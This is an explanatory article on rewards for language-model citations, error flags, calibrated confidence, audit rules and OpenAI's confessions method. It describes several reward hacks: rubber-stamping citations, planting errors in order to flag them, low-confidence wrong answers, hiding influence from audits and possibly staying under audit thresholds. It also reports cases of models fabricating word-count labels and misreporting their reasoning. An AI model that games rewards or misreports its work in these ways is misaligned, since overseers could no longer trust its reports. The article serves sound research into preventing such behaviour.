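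Their model receives a question and several retrieved passages. It writes an answer with citations, labels each citation, and then writes a corrected answer. It can label a citation correct, a mismatch (the passage doesn't support the sentence) or irrelevant (the passage may support the sentence but has no bearing on the question). In one of their examples, the question is when the United States broke away from England. A sentence about the first step towards independence cites a passage on former German and Ottoman territories, which is a mismatch. A sentence about American troops in the Gulf War cites a passage about that war, which is irrelevant to the question.

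For the training examples, a small model built to compare texts scores how consistent each sentence is with its cited passage, and another judges relevance. A stronger model, such as GPT-4o, writes the correction. Peng and colleagues keep a correction only if it improves on the first attempt in both its citations and its answer. Once the model has learned the pattern from these examples, reinforcement learning rewards each part:

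- The labels earn the share that is right minus the share that is wrong.
- The first attempt and the corrected answer each earn +1 if their citations and content both reach a set standard, and −1 otherwise.
- The corrected answer earns another +1 if neither its citations nor its content scores lower than in the first attempt, and −1 otherwise.

A model can exploit these rules too. If 80% of its citations are correct, it can label them all "correct" without checking them and still earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for its labels. If it then repeats its first attempt word for word, it also earns the +1 for the correction, because nothing has got worse. A developer could prevent this by rewarding the model more for finding a bad citation than for approving a good one, and by requiring the correction to improve on the first attempt, as Peng and colleagues do when they select their training examples.

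They tested the method on ASQA and ELI5, two sets of questions that need long answers. The table shows their results for Mistral-Orca-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4 for comparison. CaLF is an earlier method that trains only on answers with accurate citations. Citation F1 combines the share of citations that support their sentence with the share of sentences that have adequate support. The content columns give the percentage of expected answers that appear in the text.

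| Model and training | ASQA: citation F1 | ASQA: content | ELI5: citation F1 | ELI5: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 71.9 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral-Orca-7B, prompted | 55.6 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 20.8 |
| Mistral-Orca-7B, CaLF | 81.5 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 18.4 |
| Mistral-Orca-7B, FineRef | 84.9 | 43.1 | 76.3 | 21.4 |

Training raised the citation scores by about 30 points and changed the content scores by at most three. On ELI5, CaLF greatly improved the citations while the content score fell slightly, though by about as much as the results varied between runs. So a model can become much better at matching sentences to passages without getting many more answers right. CaLF, which has no self-correction, also achieved most of the gain over plain prompting. The scores measure the finished answer, not how well the model labels its own errors.

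One model supplied the reward during training, and a different one judged support in the test, whereas Gemini supplied both sets of labels in the RLFR test. The two graders may still share some mistakes, because both are programs that compare texts.

### Judging truth apart from support

A grader that only compares a claim with its source will approve a false claim when the source is wrong, as with the local history that names the wrong Finch. The Thinking-supervised Reward Model, from 2025, assesses support and correctness separately. For each sentence of an answer, it first assesses whether the documents support the sentence, then reasons about whether the sentence is correct, and then gives its verdict. A sentence can therefore count as supported but false, or as unsupported but true.

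This discourages the answering model from repeating a doubtful source. But the grader needs information that the source doesn't contain. For a common misconception, it may have learned the truth from other texts. For claim A, its training data probably contained nothing about the brothers, so its verdict on truth would be little better than its verdict on support. Goyal's databases and a second independent source don't depend on what any model has learned, though a database of titles can only show whether a cited work exists.

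### Citations found after the claim

In GopherCite's format, the claim comes before the quote, so the probability of the whole answer splits into two factors:

P(claim and quote | question) = P(claim | question) × P(quote | claim, question)

The model writes a claim and then finds a quote to support it. Menick and colleagues saw practical advantages in this order, such as being able to score a claim by itself or have the model find evidence for a claim that someone else had written. They also stated that their method doesn't guarantee that the claim was based on the quote. It may have been, since the document was in the model's input from the start. Other systems write the whole answer from memory and search for sources afterwards, so the answer can't have been based on those sources.

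If a model makes a claim first and then searches for support, it will often find some even when the claim is false. The resulting citation can look sound because the source exists, the passage matches the claim, and the reader can't see that the model wrote the claim before it searched.

Suppose claim A has a 50% chance of being true. Each document about the mathematician has a 20% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false, since some authors mix up the brothers. If the model reads one document and it supports the claim, the chance that the claim is true rises to 80%. Now suppose the model writes the claim first and then searches up to 20 independent documents until one supports it. It will succeed 99% of the time if the claim is true, but also 64% of the time if it is false. The citation it finds raises the chance that the claim is true only to 61%. The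 reader sees the same name and passage whichever way the model found the citation.

These figures are invented, but any system that picks the most convincing of many citations runs the same risk, including GopherCite when it chooses the highest-scoring of its answers. It would help if the model also reported how many documents it searched and what the uncited ones contained.

*SelfCite* (2025) introduced a reward that bears on reliance. It removes the cited passage from the documents and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same sentence. It also keeps only the cited passage and measures how much of the probability survives. Written with C for all the documents, E for the cited passage and s for the sentence, the reward is

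[log P(s | C) − log P(s | C without E)] + [log P(s | E) − log P(s | C)]

Suppose the model writes the sentence about Finch with probability 0.20 when it has every document, 0.02 without the obituary and 0.15 with the obituary alone. The first bracket is 2.30 and the second is −0.29, so the reward is 2.01. If removing the cited document barely changed the sentence's probability, the first bracket would be close to zero. The reward is computed from the answering model's own probabilities, so the method needs no human ratings or second model.

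However, this reward can misjudge citations. If the model already knows that Finch was the co-author, removing the catalogue changes little, so a good citation earns a low reward. The same happens when two documents contain the same fact and the model cites only one. And a model that relies entirely on the mistaken local history earns the full reward for citing it.

Whether the model relied on the source it cites matters more when the reader doesn't check the citation. If a reader opens the catalogue and finds Finch's name, they have the evidence they need, however the model found it. Readers who don't check are trusting that the model read the source before writing, and a citation found afterwards gives them less reason for that trust than they probably think.

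### Invented and unsupported citations in late 2026

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to newer models and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations, though some other models still do. In a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets their results as showing that the best current models' rate of fake citations is at or near zero.

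In November 2026, *Nature* reported an analysis by Queen and Zou, who revisited 50 well-known findings about language models using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They list invented citations among the 22 findings that have "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. For a starting rate of 55%, that would be about 11%, though individual models can be well above the trend. They class hallucinations in niche subjects, such as a little-known mathematician's co-authors, as weaker than before but still present. *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, from UA.News, points out that the analysis is a blog post without peer review.

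Invented references in published work have multiplied. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. They were especially common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports increases found by two Columbia University studies. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 medical and life-science papers contained a fabricated reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. In science, engineering and computing, the rate rose from one in 1,600 papers in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026.

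These counts don't contradict Queen and Zou, because they measure what authors publish. If models invented references a fifth as often but ten times as many authors used them, the number of invented references would still double. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia quoted by UA.News, suspects that wider use is the cause, including the use of older models. Publication also takes time. Turner mentions a paper published in April 2026 that tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Language models also don't produce every fake reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the researchers who did the biomedical audit also list paper mills, which sell fabricated studies, and deliberate misconduct as causes.

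Citations to real sources that don't support the claim are a more persistent problem. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured it using 950 initial questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each with two follow-ups. The model had to cite a source for every factual statement. A judging program searched the web, opened the full text of the sources, including PDFs, and checked whether they supported what the model had written. In one case, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but made up part of the content it attributed to the paper.

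On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had error rates of 7% for references and 29.5% for content. If both rates are shares of the same claims, at least 22.5% of the claims cited a real source that didn't support them. Across all four subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2% of cases, according to The Decoder. More reasoning didn't reliably help, because models that reasoned longer also wrote longer answers with more claims to get wrong.

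Fan and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and the strongest models they tested have since had several successors. They also chose hard questions, so 30% is too pessimistic for everyday use and possibly for current models. But Queen and Zou's case study measures only whether a cited work exists, so the fact that invented references have nearly disappeared isn't evidence that citations have improved as much in supporting the claims they are attached to.

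Retractions show that bad citations can get published when people check only whether the sources exist. A Korean journal published a government-funded study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. One of the sources was a Chinese government policy document on eye health.

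## What happens when one reward covers both the answer and the flag

A citation reward scores the evidence given for a claim. To train flags, a developer also has to decide how many points to deduct for a false claim that the model has marked as doubtful, and whether to reward the mark itself. If one reward covers both the answer and the flag, a model can sometimes raise its score by making the answer worse.

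### When only the answer earns a reward

The simplest choice is to reward only the answer and hope the model keeps flagging its errors. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested something close to this with puzzles that require reaching a target number from four given numbers. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, that had learned from examples to admit failed attempts. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only solved puzzles, and repeated the run 20 times.

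The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the test puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted varied far more, from 26% to 90%. The average fell only slightly, from 68% before training to 63% after, so the reward left the habit of admitting failure to chance rather than removing it. When the team kept the random seed fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, the share of admitted failures still ranged from 19% to 85%.

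A control experiment used a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question". When the training examples contained the phrase but no rule for when to use it, it appeared in 0% to 90% of outputs, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A flag is therefore more likely to survive if training specifies when to use it.

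Rewarding only the answer can also make models less likely to admit failure. Admissions appear in failed attempts, and the algorithm lowers the probability of everything in a low-scoring output, including the admission. In a small pilot, Feng and colleagues kept the training signal from affecting the admission, and the share of failures the models admitted rose by an average of 19 percentage points. This didn't reliably reduce the differences between runs. Penalizing drift from the starting model on failed puzzles did reduce them, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

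### A bonus for a correct flag

The derivation below illustrates what can happen when a developer adds a bonus for flagging a false claim. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from the literature.

The model loses c points when the grader identifies a claim as false. Ordinary grading catches an unflagged false claim with probability d. A correct flag earns a bonus b but also reveals the error, so the model is certain to lose c.

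| What the model writes | Average reward |
|---|---|
| A true claim without a flag | 0 |
| A false claim without a flag | −cd |
| A false claim with a flag | b − c |

Flagging a false claim earns at least as much as leaving it unmarked when b − c ≥ −cd, or equivalently b ≥ c(1 − d). But if b is greater than c, a flagged false claim earns more than a true claim, so the model gains from *planted errors*, false claims it writes to collect the reward for flagging them.

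With c = 1 and d = 0.4, the bonus must be between 0.6 and 1. At 0.8, the model loses 0.4 points on average for an unflagged error and 0.2 for a flagged one, so it scores highest by writing true claims and flagging any error it makes. At 0.5, it scores higher by leaving its errors unflagged. At 1.2, it gains 0.2 points for every error it plants and flags.

A model rarely knows for certain that a claim is false. If the claim has a chance q of being false, and a false alarm costs f points, a flag changes the average reward by

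q × (b − c(1 − d)) − (1 − q) × f

If false alarms carry no penalty, the model maximizes its expected score by flagging every claim. With b = 0.8, flagging a claim with even a 2% chance of being false adds 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 points on average. All ten claims in the mathematician's biography would then be flagged, so the flags wouldn't help the reader find the likely errors. With a penalty of 0.05 for each false alarm, flagging raises the expected score only for claims with more than a 20% chance of being false. The model then flags only claim A (the co-author, 50%) and claim B (the birth year, 30%). Allowing only one flag per answer would also stop over-flagging.

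These sums assume that the grader catches every kind of error equally often. In the biography, it would probably catch a wrong birth year much more often than a wrong co-author. Suppose d is 0.1 for claim A and 0.9 for claim B, the bonus is 0.7 and false alarms are free:

- Flagging claim A changes the average reward by 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.10.
- Flagging claim B changes it by 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.1) = +0.18.

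The model therefore flags the birth year, which the grader would have corrected anyway, and leaves the co-author unflagged. A reader needs the flag on the co-author (claim A) instead, because that claim is more likely to be wrong and harder to check.

The developer could raise the bonus to 0.95, which makes it worth flagging claim A as well. But c probably varies between claims too, so a bonus high enough to get well-hidden errors flagged can also reward the model for planting trivial ones. If the grader takes off only 0.2 points for a wrong middle initial, a model that plants one and flags it gains 0.75 points.

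Penalizing unflagged errors more heavily than flagged ones avoids this conflict. Suppose there is no bonus, a flagged error loses 1 point, and an unflagged error loses 12 if the grader catches it. If claim A is false and the grader has a 10% chance of catching it, leaving it unflagged loses 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 points on average, so the model does better by flagging it. Planting an error in order to flag it always loses a point. False alarms would still need a penalty, and the model might respond to the heavier penalty on unflagged errors by leaving out useful claims.

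### Planted errors

People can respond to such a reward too. *AI Mistake Seeding*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a school that graded pupils on a draft, its proofreading and its corrections. The author's cousin got a bad mark for the next step because his first draft had too few errors. In later essays, he deliberately made spelling and grammar mistakes so he could correct them.

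The post considers whether training could teach a chatbot to do the same across several messages. One obstacle, according to the post, is that training usually rewards only the latest message, so a model can gain by correcting an earlier mistake but gets no credit for having made it. The effect would need an outer loop that links one round of training to the next. For example, a developer might discard the worst answers after each round and use the rest as material for the next. A habit of making small mistakes and correcting any visible mistake could survive the first round with middling scores, then score better in the next round because there would be more mistakes to correct. The post presents this as a hypothesis, without an experiment.

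If the flag and the error are in the same answer, a model can learn to plant errors and flag them without an outer loop. The algorithm raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring answer, including both the planted claim and the flag. Without the protection that separate messages give a chatbot, the main safeguard left is to keep the bonus for flagging smaller than the reward lost to the error.

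Bonuses larger than that loss can be safe for other kinds of report. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, an untested proposal from the same community, concerns tests that a model can pass by cheating. The developer would give the model more than full marks, say 110%, for an accepted report that a test has such a flaw. The model can't plant the flaw, because it didn't write the test. It could still report flaws that don't exist, so the developer would include some tests it believes are secure and treat a report on any of them as suspicious. A developer could similarly guard against false alarms about factual errors by including questions whose answers it already knows.

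Another protection is to apply the reward for the flag only to the flag's tokens, and not to the words of the claim. The separation would be incomplete, because the same weights produce both. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does the reverse, keeping the reward for true claims from directly changing the model's stated confidence. Its model writes a list of claims with a confidence value for each. After one stage trains the confidence values, a second stage rewards true claims and leaves the confidence tokens out of the update. Confessions, second outputs that OpenAI rewards solely for honesty, take the separation further.

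To detect planted errors, a developer has to count the false claims in the answers as well as the correct flags. A rise in correct flags is no improvement if the model also makes more errors than before. Asking the model about each flagged claim in a separate session would help. An error that the model can correct at once is suspicious, though Yang and Jia collected many such errors from models that had no reward for planting them.

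### A probability for every claim

The model can state a probability of error for each claim instead of choosing which claims to flag. Software can then flag every claim whose probability is above a threshold, which a cautious reader can set lower than a hurried reader would. The reward now has to be highest, on average, when the model states the true probability.

Squared error does this. Let q be the chance that a claim is false and r the chance that the model states. The model loses (1 − r)² if the claim is false and r² if it is true, so its average loss is

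q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the probability the model outputs, and the second is zero only when r = q. Claim B has a 30% chance of being false, so its average loss is 0.21 if the model outputs 30%, 0.25 if it outputs 50%, and 0.30 if it outputs 0%.

Without the squaring, the loss would be the absolute difference between the stated chance and the outcome, and its average for claim B would be 0.3 + 0.4r. That is lowest at r = 0, so the model would do best to present the claim as certainly true. Statisticians call a rule a *proper scoring rule* if reporting the true probability gives the best average score. The squared loss is one such rule, known as the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

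By itself, the Brier score still leaves room for planted errors. A model that writes an absurd claim and gives it a 100% chance of being false has a loss of zero, which is better than an honest 30% on a real birth year. The reward also has to pay for being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives one answer and its confidence s that the answer is right, and earns

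- 1 − (1 − s)² if the answer is right, and
- −s² if it is wrong.

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore earns the most on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence, as Damani and colleagues prove.

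The balance between the two parts matters. If a developer doubled the weight on the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, less than a deliberately wrong answer could earn. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, causes the same problem at normal weight because its penalty has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the resulting exploit, in which the model gives wrong answers with almost no confidence. By the formula, this earns more reward than an honest attempt whenever the best honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

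*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives the same reward as RLCR from the confidence thresholds of Kalai and colleagues, under which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. After rescaling, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If a reader with threshold t uses the answer only when the model's stated confidence s is above t, then averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns s − s²/2 and a wrong one loses s²/2. Doubling these amounts gives RLCR's reward. The Brier score thus corresponds to readers whose tolerance for error is spread evenly, and a developer whose readers are mostly cautious could give more weight to the high thresholds.

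Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained the model on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, with some or all of the relevant paragraphs removed. They also tested it on six other question sets. A lower calibration error is better, as is a higher AUC, which measures ranking.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUC |
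|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, but the ordinary reward had made calibration on those questions worse than before training.

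The AUC matters more for flagging, and 0.69 is modest. On HotpotQA, the answer's token probabilities ranked right and wrong answers slightly better, at 0.72, without any training in confidence. On the other datasets they scored 0.60, worse than RLCR. So the reward corrected how high or low the confidence values were far better than it corrected their order. The test also used one short answer per question, so the model didn't have to compare the claims in a long text. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

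Long answers need a confidence rating for each statement. In *LoVeC* (2025), a model rates each statement it writes from 0 to 10, and a logarithmic reward scores the ratings against a fact-check. A false statement rated 0 matches the fact-check as well as a true one rated 10, so the confidence reward can't by itself make the text more accurate. *LoVeC* also uses other rewards, including one for informative text.

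In long text, a reward for true claims can encourage the model to keep adding doubtful ones, since some may be right. *Think Through Uncertainty* therefore gives 1 point for each true claim and subtracts a small fixed penalty for every claim, true or false. A claim with a 70% chance of being true adds 0.7 minus the penalty on average. With a penalty of 0.6, the model would keep the birth year and drop the co-author, which has only a 50% chance of being right. A low penalty leaves more doubtful claims in the text, where the model can flag them.

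### Checking only some of the claims

All these rewards require checking whether each claim is true, which is expensive if every claim needs a web search, as Prasad and colleagues' estimate for RLFR showed. A developer may therefore audit only some claims, and the obvious choice is those the model rates as most doubtful.

Checking only flagged claims undoes the protection of a proper scoring rule. If the model honestly gives claim B a 30% chance of being false, it loses an average of 0.21 points when audited. If it states 0, it avoids the audit and loses nothing. The bonus scheme also fails, because d falls to zero for unflagged claims. Honest flagging then requires b to be at least c, but planting errors raises the reward as soon as b exceeds c, so no safe range is left.

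Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse this problem for a different kind of self-report. Their models answer a question and then rate how much each part of the input influenced the answer. To check a rating, the researchers replace that part three times and count how often the answer changes. They score the rating by its squared distance from the result. Because they can check only some parts, they compare rules for choosing which ones.

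They first computed the best possible reports for an ideal score-maximising program, using measurements from 4,000 model answers:

- When the chance of an audit rose in proportion to the rating, the program reported 36.9% of the parts as having no influence although they did. It rated the other 63.1% correctly.
- Adding a bonus for every reported part that an audit checked reversed the problem. The program now exaggerated the influence of 63.1% of the parts.
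- When audits ignored the ratings, all the reports were truthful.
- When 10% of the audits ignored the ratings and the rest followed them, about 98% of the reports were truthful.

The figure of 63.1% appears twice, which suggests that most of the correct ratings under the first rule were zeros for parts that had no influence. If so, the program disclosed almost none of the parts that did have influence. With flags, a model trained under the first rule leaves its errors unflagged, while the bonus makes it flag too often.

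Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving a small part of the budget for audits that ignore the report. The 10% that worked in their experiment would be far too little for the biography. By their formula, honest reporting on the ten claims beats reporting all zeros only when the reserved share is above about 85%. The biography needs more because its outcomes are more uncertain. In their experiment, many parts of the input had no influence at all, and the score averaged three trials. The co-author claim has a 50% chance of being false, and a check finds it either true or false, so an honest report still loses 0.25 on average at every audit. Even above 85%, the model could gain a little by shading its numbers if they affect which claims are audited. Stating the exact probability is the best choice only when the audit rule ignores the report.

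Random audits also help with the bonus scheme, but they have to be frequent. Suppose a thorough audit covers half of the unflagged claims, chosen at random. The chance that an error in claim A goes undetected falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and flagging the claim now gains 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.125 instead of losing 0.10. But if the model may flag only one claim, it still gains more by flagging the birth year than the co-author, unless random audits cover more than two thirds of the unflagged claims.

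The same paper also tested five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models read a description of the audit rule and chose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed each report's expected reward, they nearly always picked the report with the highest, which meant hiding influence under the proportional rule and telling the truth under the random one. Without those figures, they adapted much less to the rule. The experiment didn't change their weights, so it shows that the models can follow a stated incentive but is only weak evidence that they find one for themselves.

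A model can learn to exploit a reward through reinforcement learning without working out the reward rule, but it first has to produce the exploiting behaviour by chance, which Goyal's citation model never did. A theoretical loophole in the reward is a reason to test for exploits during training, but a weaker reason to expect one in every run.

Models also under-report without any reward for doing so. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, John does well on the maths questions in a job interview and Helen does badly, and the model is asked who is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated the candidates' identity as having zero importance, but its answer changed when the researchers altered it. An audit that followed the model's ratings would not have checked for this effect.

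### Small frequent penalties and large rare ones

A developer who can run only a few audits might try to compensate with heavier penalties. A 2% chance of losing 50 points carries the same average loss as a 20% chance of losing 5. Under the classic economic theory of punishment, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, the two should deter equally. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) show in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that, in a general model of fraud and audits, a larger penalty can only help the auditor.

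Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off in training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a small model based on Qwen3-1.7B to score well on a reward model that could be fooled, and used two larger reward models together as a better measure of quality. When an answer was audited, the better measure replaced the ordinary reward, and the model received a penalty proportional to how far the ordinary reward had overrated the answer, beyond a fixed tolerance. The table shows how often two other judge models preferred the trained model's answers to its answers from before reinforcement learning.

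| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Across the three audited conditions, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audits (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, because when penalties are rare and large, a few unlucky answers dominate each weight update. The 12-point penalty for an unflagged error in the earlier example could cause the same problem, since the grader would impose it in only one out of ten cases where claim A is false and unflagged.

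The comparison holds the average fine equal across audit rates, but more audits take more work. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% produced most of the improvement, while raising it from 5% to 20% added less than one point and required four times as many audits. Auditing at 5% without a fine reached only 68.0%, so most of the gain at that rate came from the fine rather than the extra information about quality.

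In the same study, Wang and colleagues compared random audits with targeted ones, which checked an answer whenever the ordinary reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. The two kinds improved the win rate about equally per audit. The developer could set the rate of random audits, but targeted audits grew from a planned 5% of answers to 8.2% as the model changed. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a targeted audit, which might mean the model had learned to stay under it. But the difference from random audits could be due to chance, and the total number of audits rose, so the evidence for evasion is weak.

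This experiment graded the general quality of answers and used no flags. It supports frequent, mild penalties for unflagged errors, but doesn't show how large their advantage would be in training models to flag errors.

### Errors that the validator accepts

More audits help only if the validator, the outside check that decides whether a claim is false, can detect the error. Neither reward model in Wang and colleagues' main experiments checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. The other gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Models trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. A reward model that graded flags by their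 appearance could likewise encourage models to look careful by giving many hedged warnings, few of them correct.

Such errors can't be detected from the training record alone. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that if a validator accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, its verdicts look exactly the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. An alarm that uses only this record would therefore go off equally often whether or not the validator had accepted wrong answers.

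Moya and colleagues work around the limit by auditing some of the accepted answers with a check that does reveal whether they are correct, then using the results to correct the direction of training. In experiments with simplified learning problems and a language model, this reduced the wrong answers that the validator accepted and increased the correct ones.

For the biography, the audit must use a source that the validator didn't. If the validator relies on the local history that names the wrong Finch, it will mark a correct flag on claim A as a false alarm, however often it checks. The auditor would have to find the paper itself and read the name on it.

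## Giving admissions a reward of their own

Under the bonus scheme, a developer has to balance the reward for a flag against the penalty for the error, because both count toward one score. Scoring the admission separately removes that need. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and co-authors at OpenAI published a method of this kind, which they call *confessions*. The model answers as usual and then writes a second text, rewarded only for honesty, about where the answer fell short.

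### From answer to confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the training, which has five steps:

1. The model answers a request, and graders score the answer in the ordinary way, for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not from the user, asks the model for a report on its last answer.
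3. The model writes the report. It lists every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. For each, it assesses whether the answer complied. It then lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge model scores the report on whether the list of objectives is complete, whether the assessment is accurate and whether the uncertainties are all there.
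5. The training algorithm applies this score to the report alone. An admission can neither lower nor raise the reward for the answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the real count. In its confession, it wrote that it had described the sport as asked but had missed the word counts.

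This format suits instructions better than facts. For the mathematician's biography, the model might list "state the facts correctly" as one objective, but a single verdict on ten claims wouldn't show the reader which one to check. The report would have to list each claim as a separate objective. A doubt about the co-author would fit better in the list of uncertainties, since it means only that the claim might be false.

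The judge works without labels showing whether the answer actually complied. Barak and colleagues consider this an advantage because developers can add confessions to any training task. But without labels, the reward measures honesty only as well as the judge can recognise it.

### Keeping the reward away from the answer

The training algorithm also has to keep the two rewards separate. If it added them together and credited the total to everything the model wrote, the model could gain by planting errors and confessing them, even without a bonus for doing so. As an invented example, suppose an accepted confession earns 1 point, and the judge accepts 70% of honest confessions about a subtle weakness but 95% of those about an obvious error. If an obvious error lowers the answer's reward by 0.1 points, planting one and confessing it instead of the subtle weakness raises the total by 0.25 − 0.1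 = 0.15 points on average.

To see how separation prevents this, write x for the question, y for the answer and c for the confession. A_y and A_c are the amounts by which the answer and the confession scored above average. With a shared reward, the algorithm changes the model's weights in the direction

(A_y + A_c) × [∇ log P(y | x) + ∇ log P(c | x, y)]

where ∇ log P(y | x) is the change that makes the answer more probable. A good confession therefore also makes the answer before it more probable, including any planted error. With separate rewards, the direction is

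A_y × ∇ log P(y | x) + A_c × ∇ log P(c | x, y)

and the confession's score no longer affects the term for the answer. This matches OpenAI's statement that the confession rewards apply exclusively to the confession. The separation also protects the admission from a bad answer's low score, which in Feng and colleagues' pilot had been making admissions of failure less likely.

Both terms still change the same weights. Barak and colleagues see this as a benefit because the confessing model can draw on its activations from writing the answer, which an outside monitor can't do. But training on confessions could also change the answers indirectly.

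Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) saw habits spread in this way in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They trained Claude models to be honest in a specially marked "honest-only" format, hoping to keep it distinct from ordinary replies. The models still sometimes lied in that format, and the training also made their ordinary replies more honest. That side effect was welcome, but it shows that training in a separate format can also change how a model behaves outside it.

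Separate rewards remove the direct incentive to plant errors, but that doesn't prove that answers stay the same. OpenAI trained a control model in the same way but without confessions. Counting the false claims in both models' answers would show whether confession training had made errors more common.

### How often the model fails to confess

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks that were unlike those in training and designed to provoke scheming, cheating, hallucinations and violations of instructions. On average across these tests, the probability that the model failed to comply and didn't confess was 4.4%.

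Taken literally, that is a share of all answers, so the share of failures that the model doesn't confess must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model had misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them.

The average also combines very different kinds of failure. If nine tests had a rate of 1% and a hallucination test had a rate of 35%, for example, the average would still be 4.4%. We therefore can't use the 4.4% to estimate how often a model fails to report a false fact.

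The reasons for the missed confessions suggest that factual errors are harder to get a model to confess. Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. Barak and colleagues also report that the model was more likely to miss a failure caused by genuine confusion than one caused by deliberate misbehaviour. A model that invents a page number may have a record of doing so in its reasoning, but a model that learned a misprinted birth year has no such record of the error. It would honestly list the year among the objectives it had met.

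Most false claims in an ordinary answer probably lie between these two cases. The model has some doubt about the co-author, but it hasn't broken a rule on purpose. Whether the reader learns of this doubt depends on the list of uncertainties, which the judge scores for coverage. If the judge doesn't penalise needless entries, the model scores best by listing every claim it can, as it would with a flagging bonus that doesn't penalise false alarms.

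In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, using a somewhat improved version of the method. Another model sorted the confessions by how they treated the bad behaviour each test targeted. When the behaviour hadn't occurred, training changed little, because the untrained model's reports were already mostly correct. When it had occurred, the trained model was considerably more likely to report that an objective had failed because of it. The untrained model more often discussed the behaviour but said it was unsure whether it had occurred.

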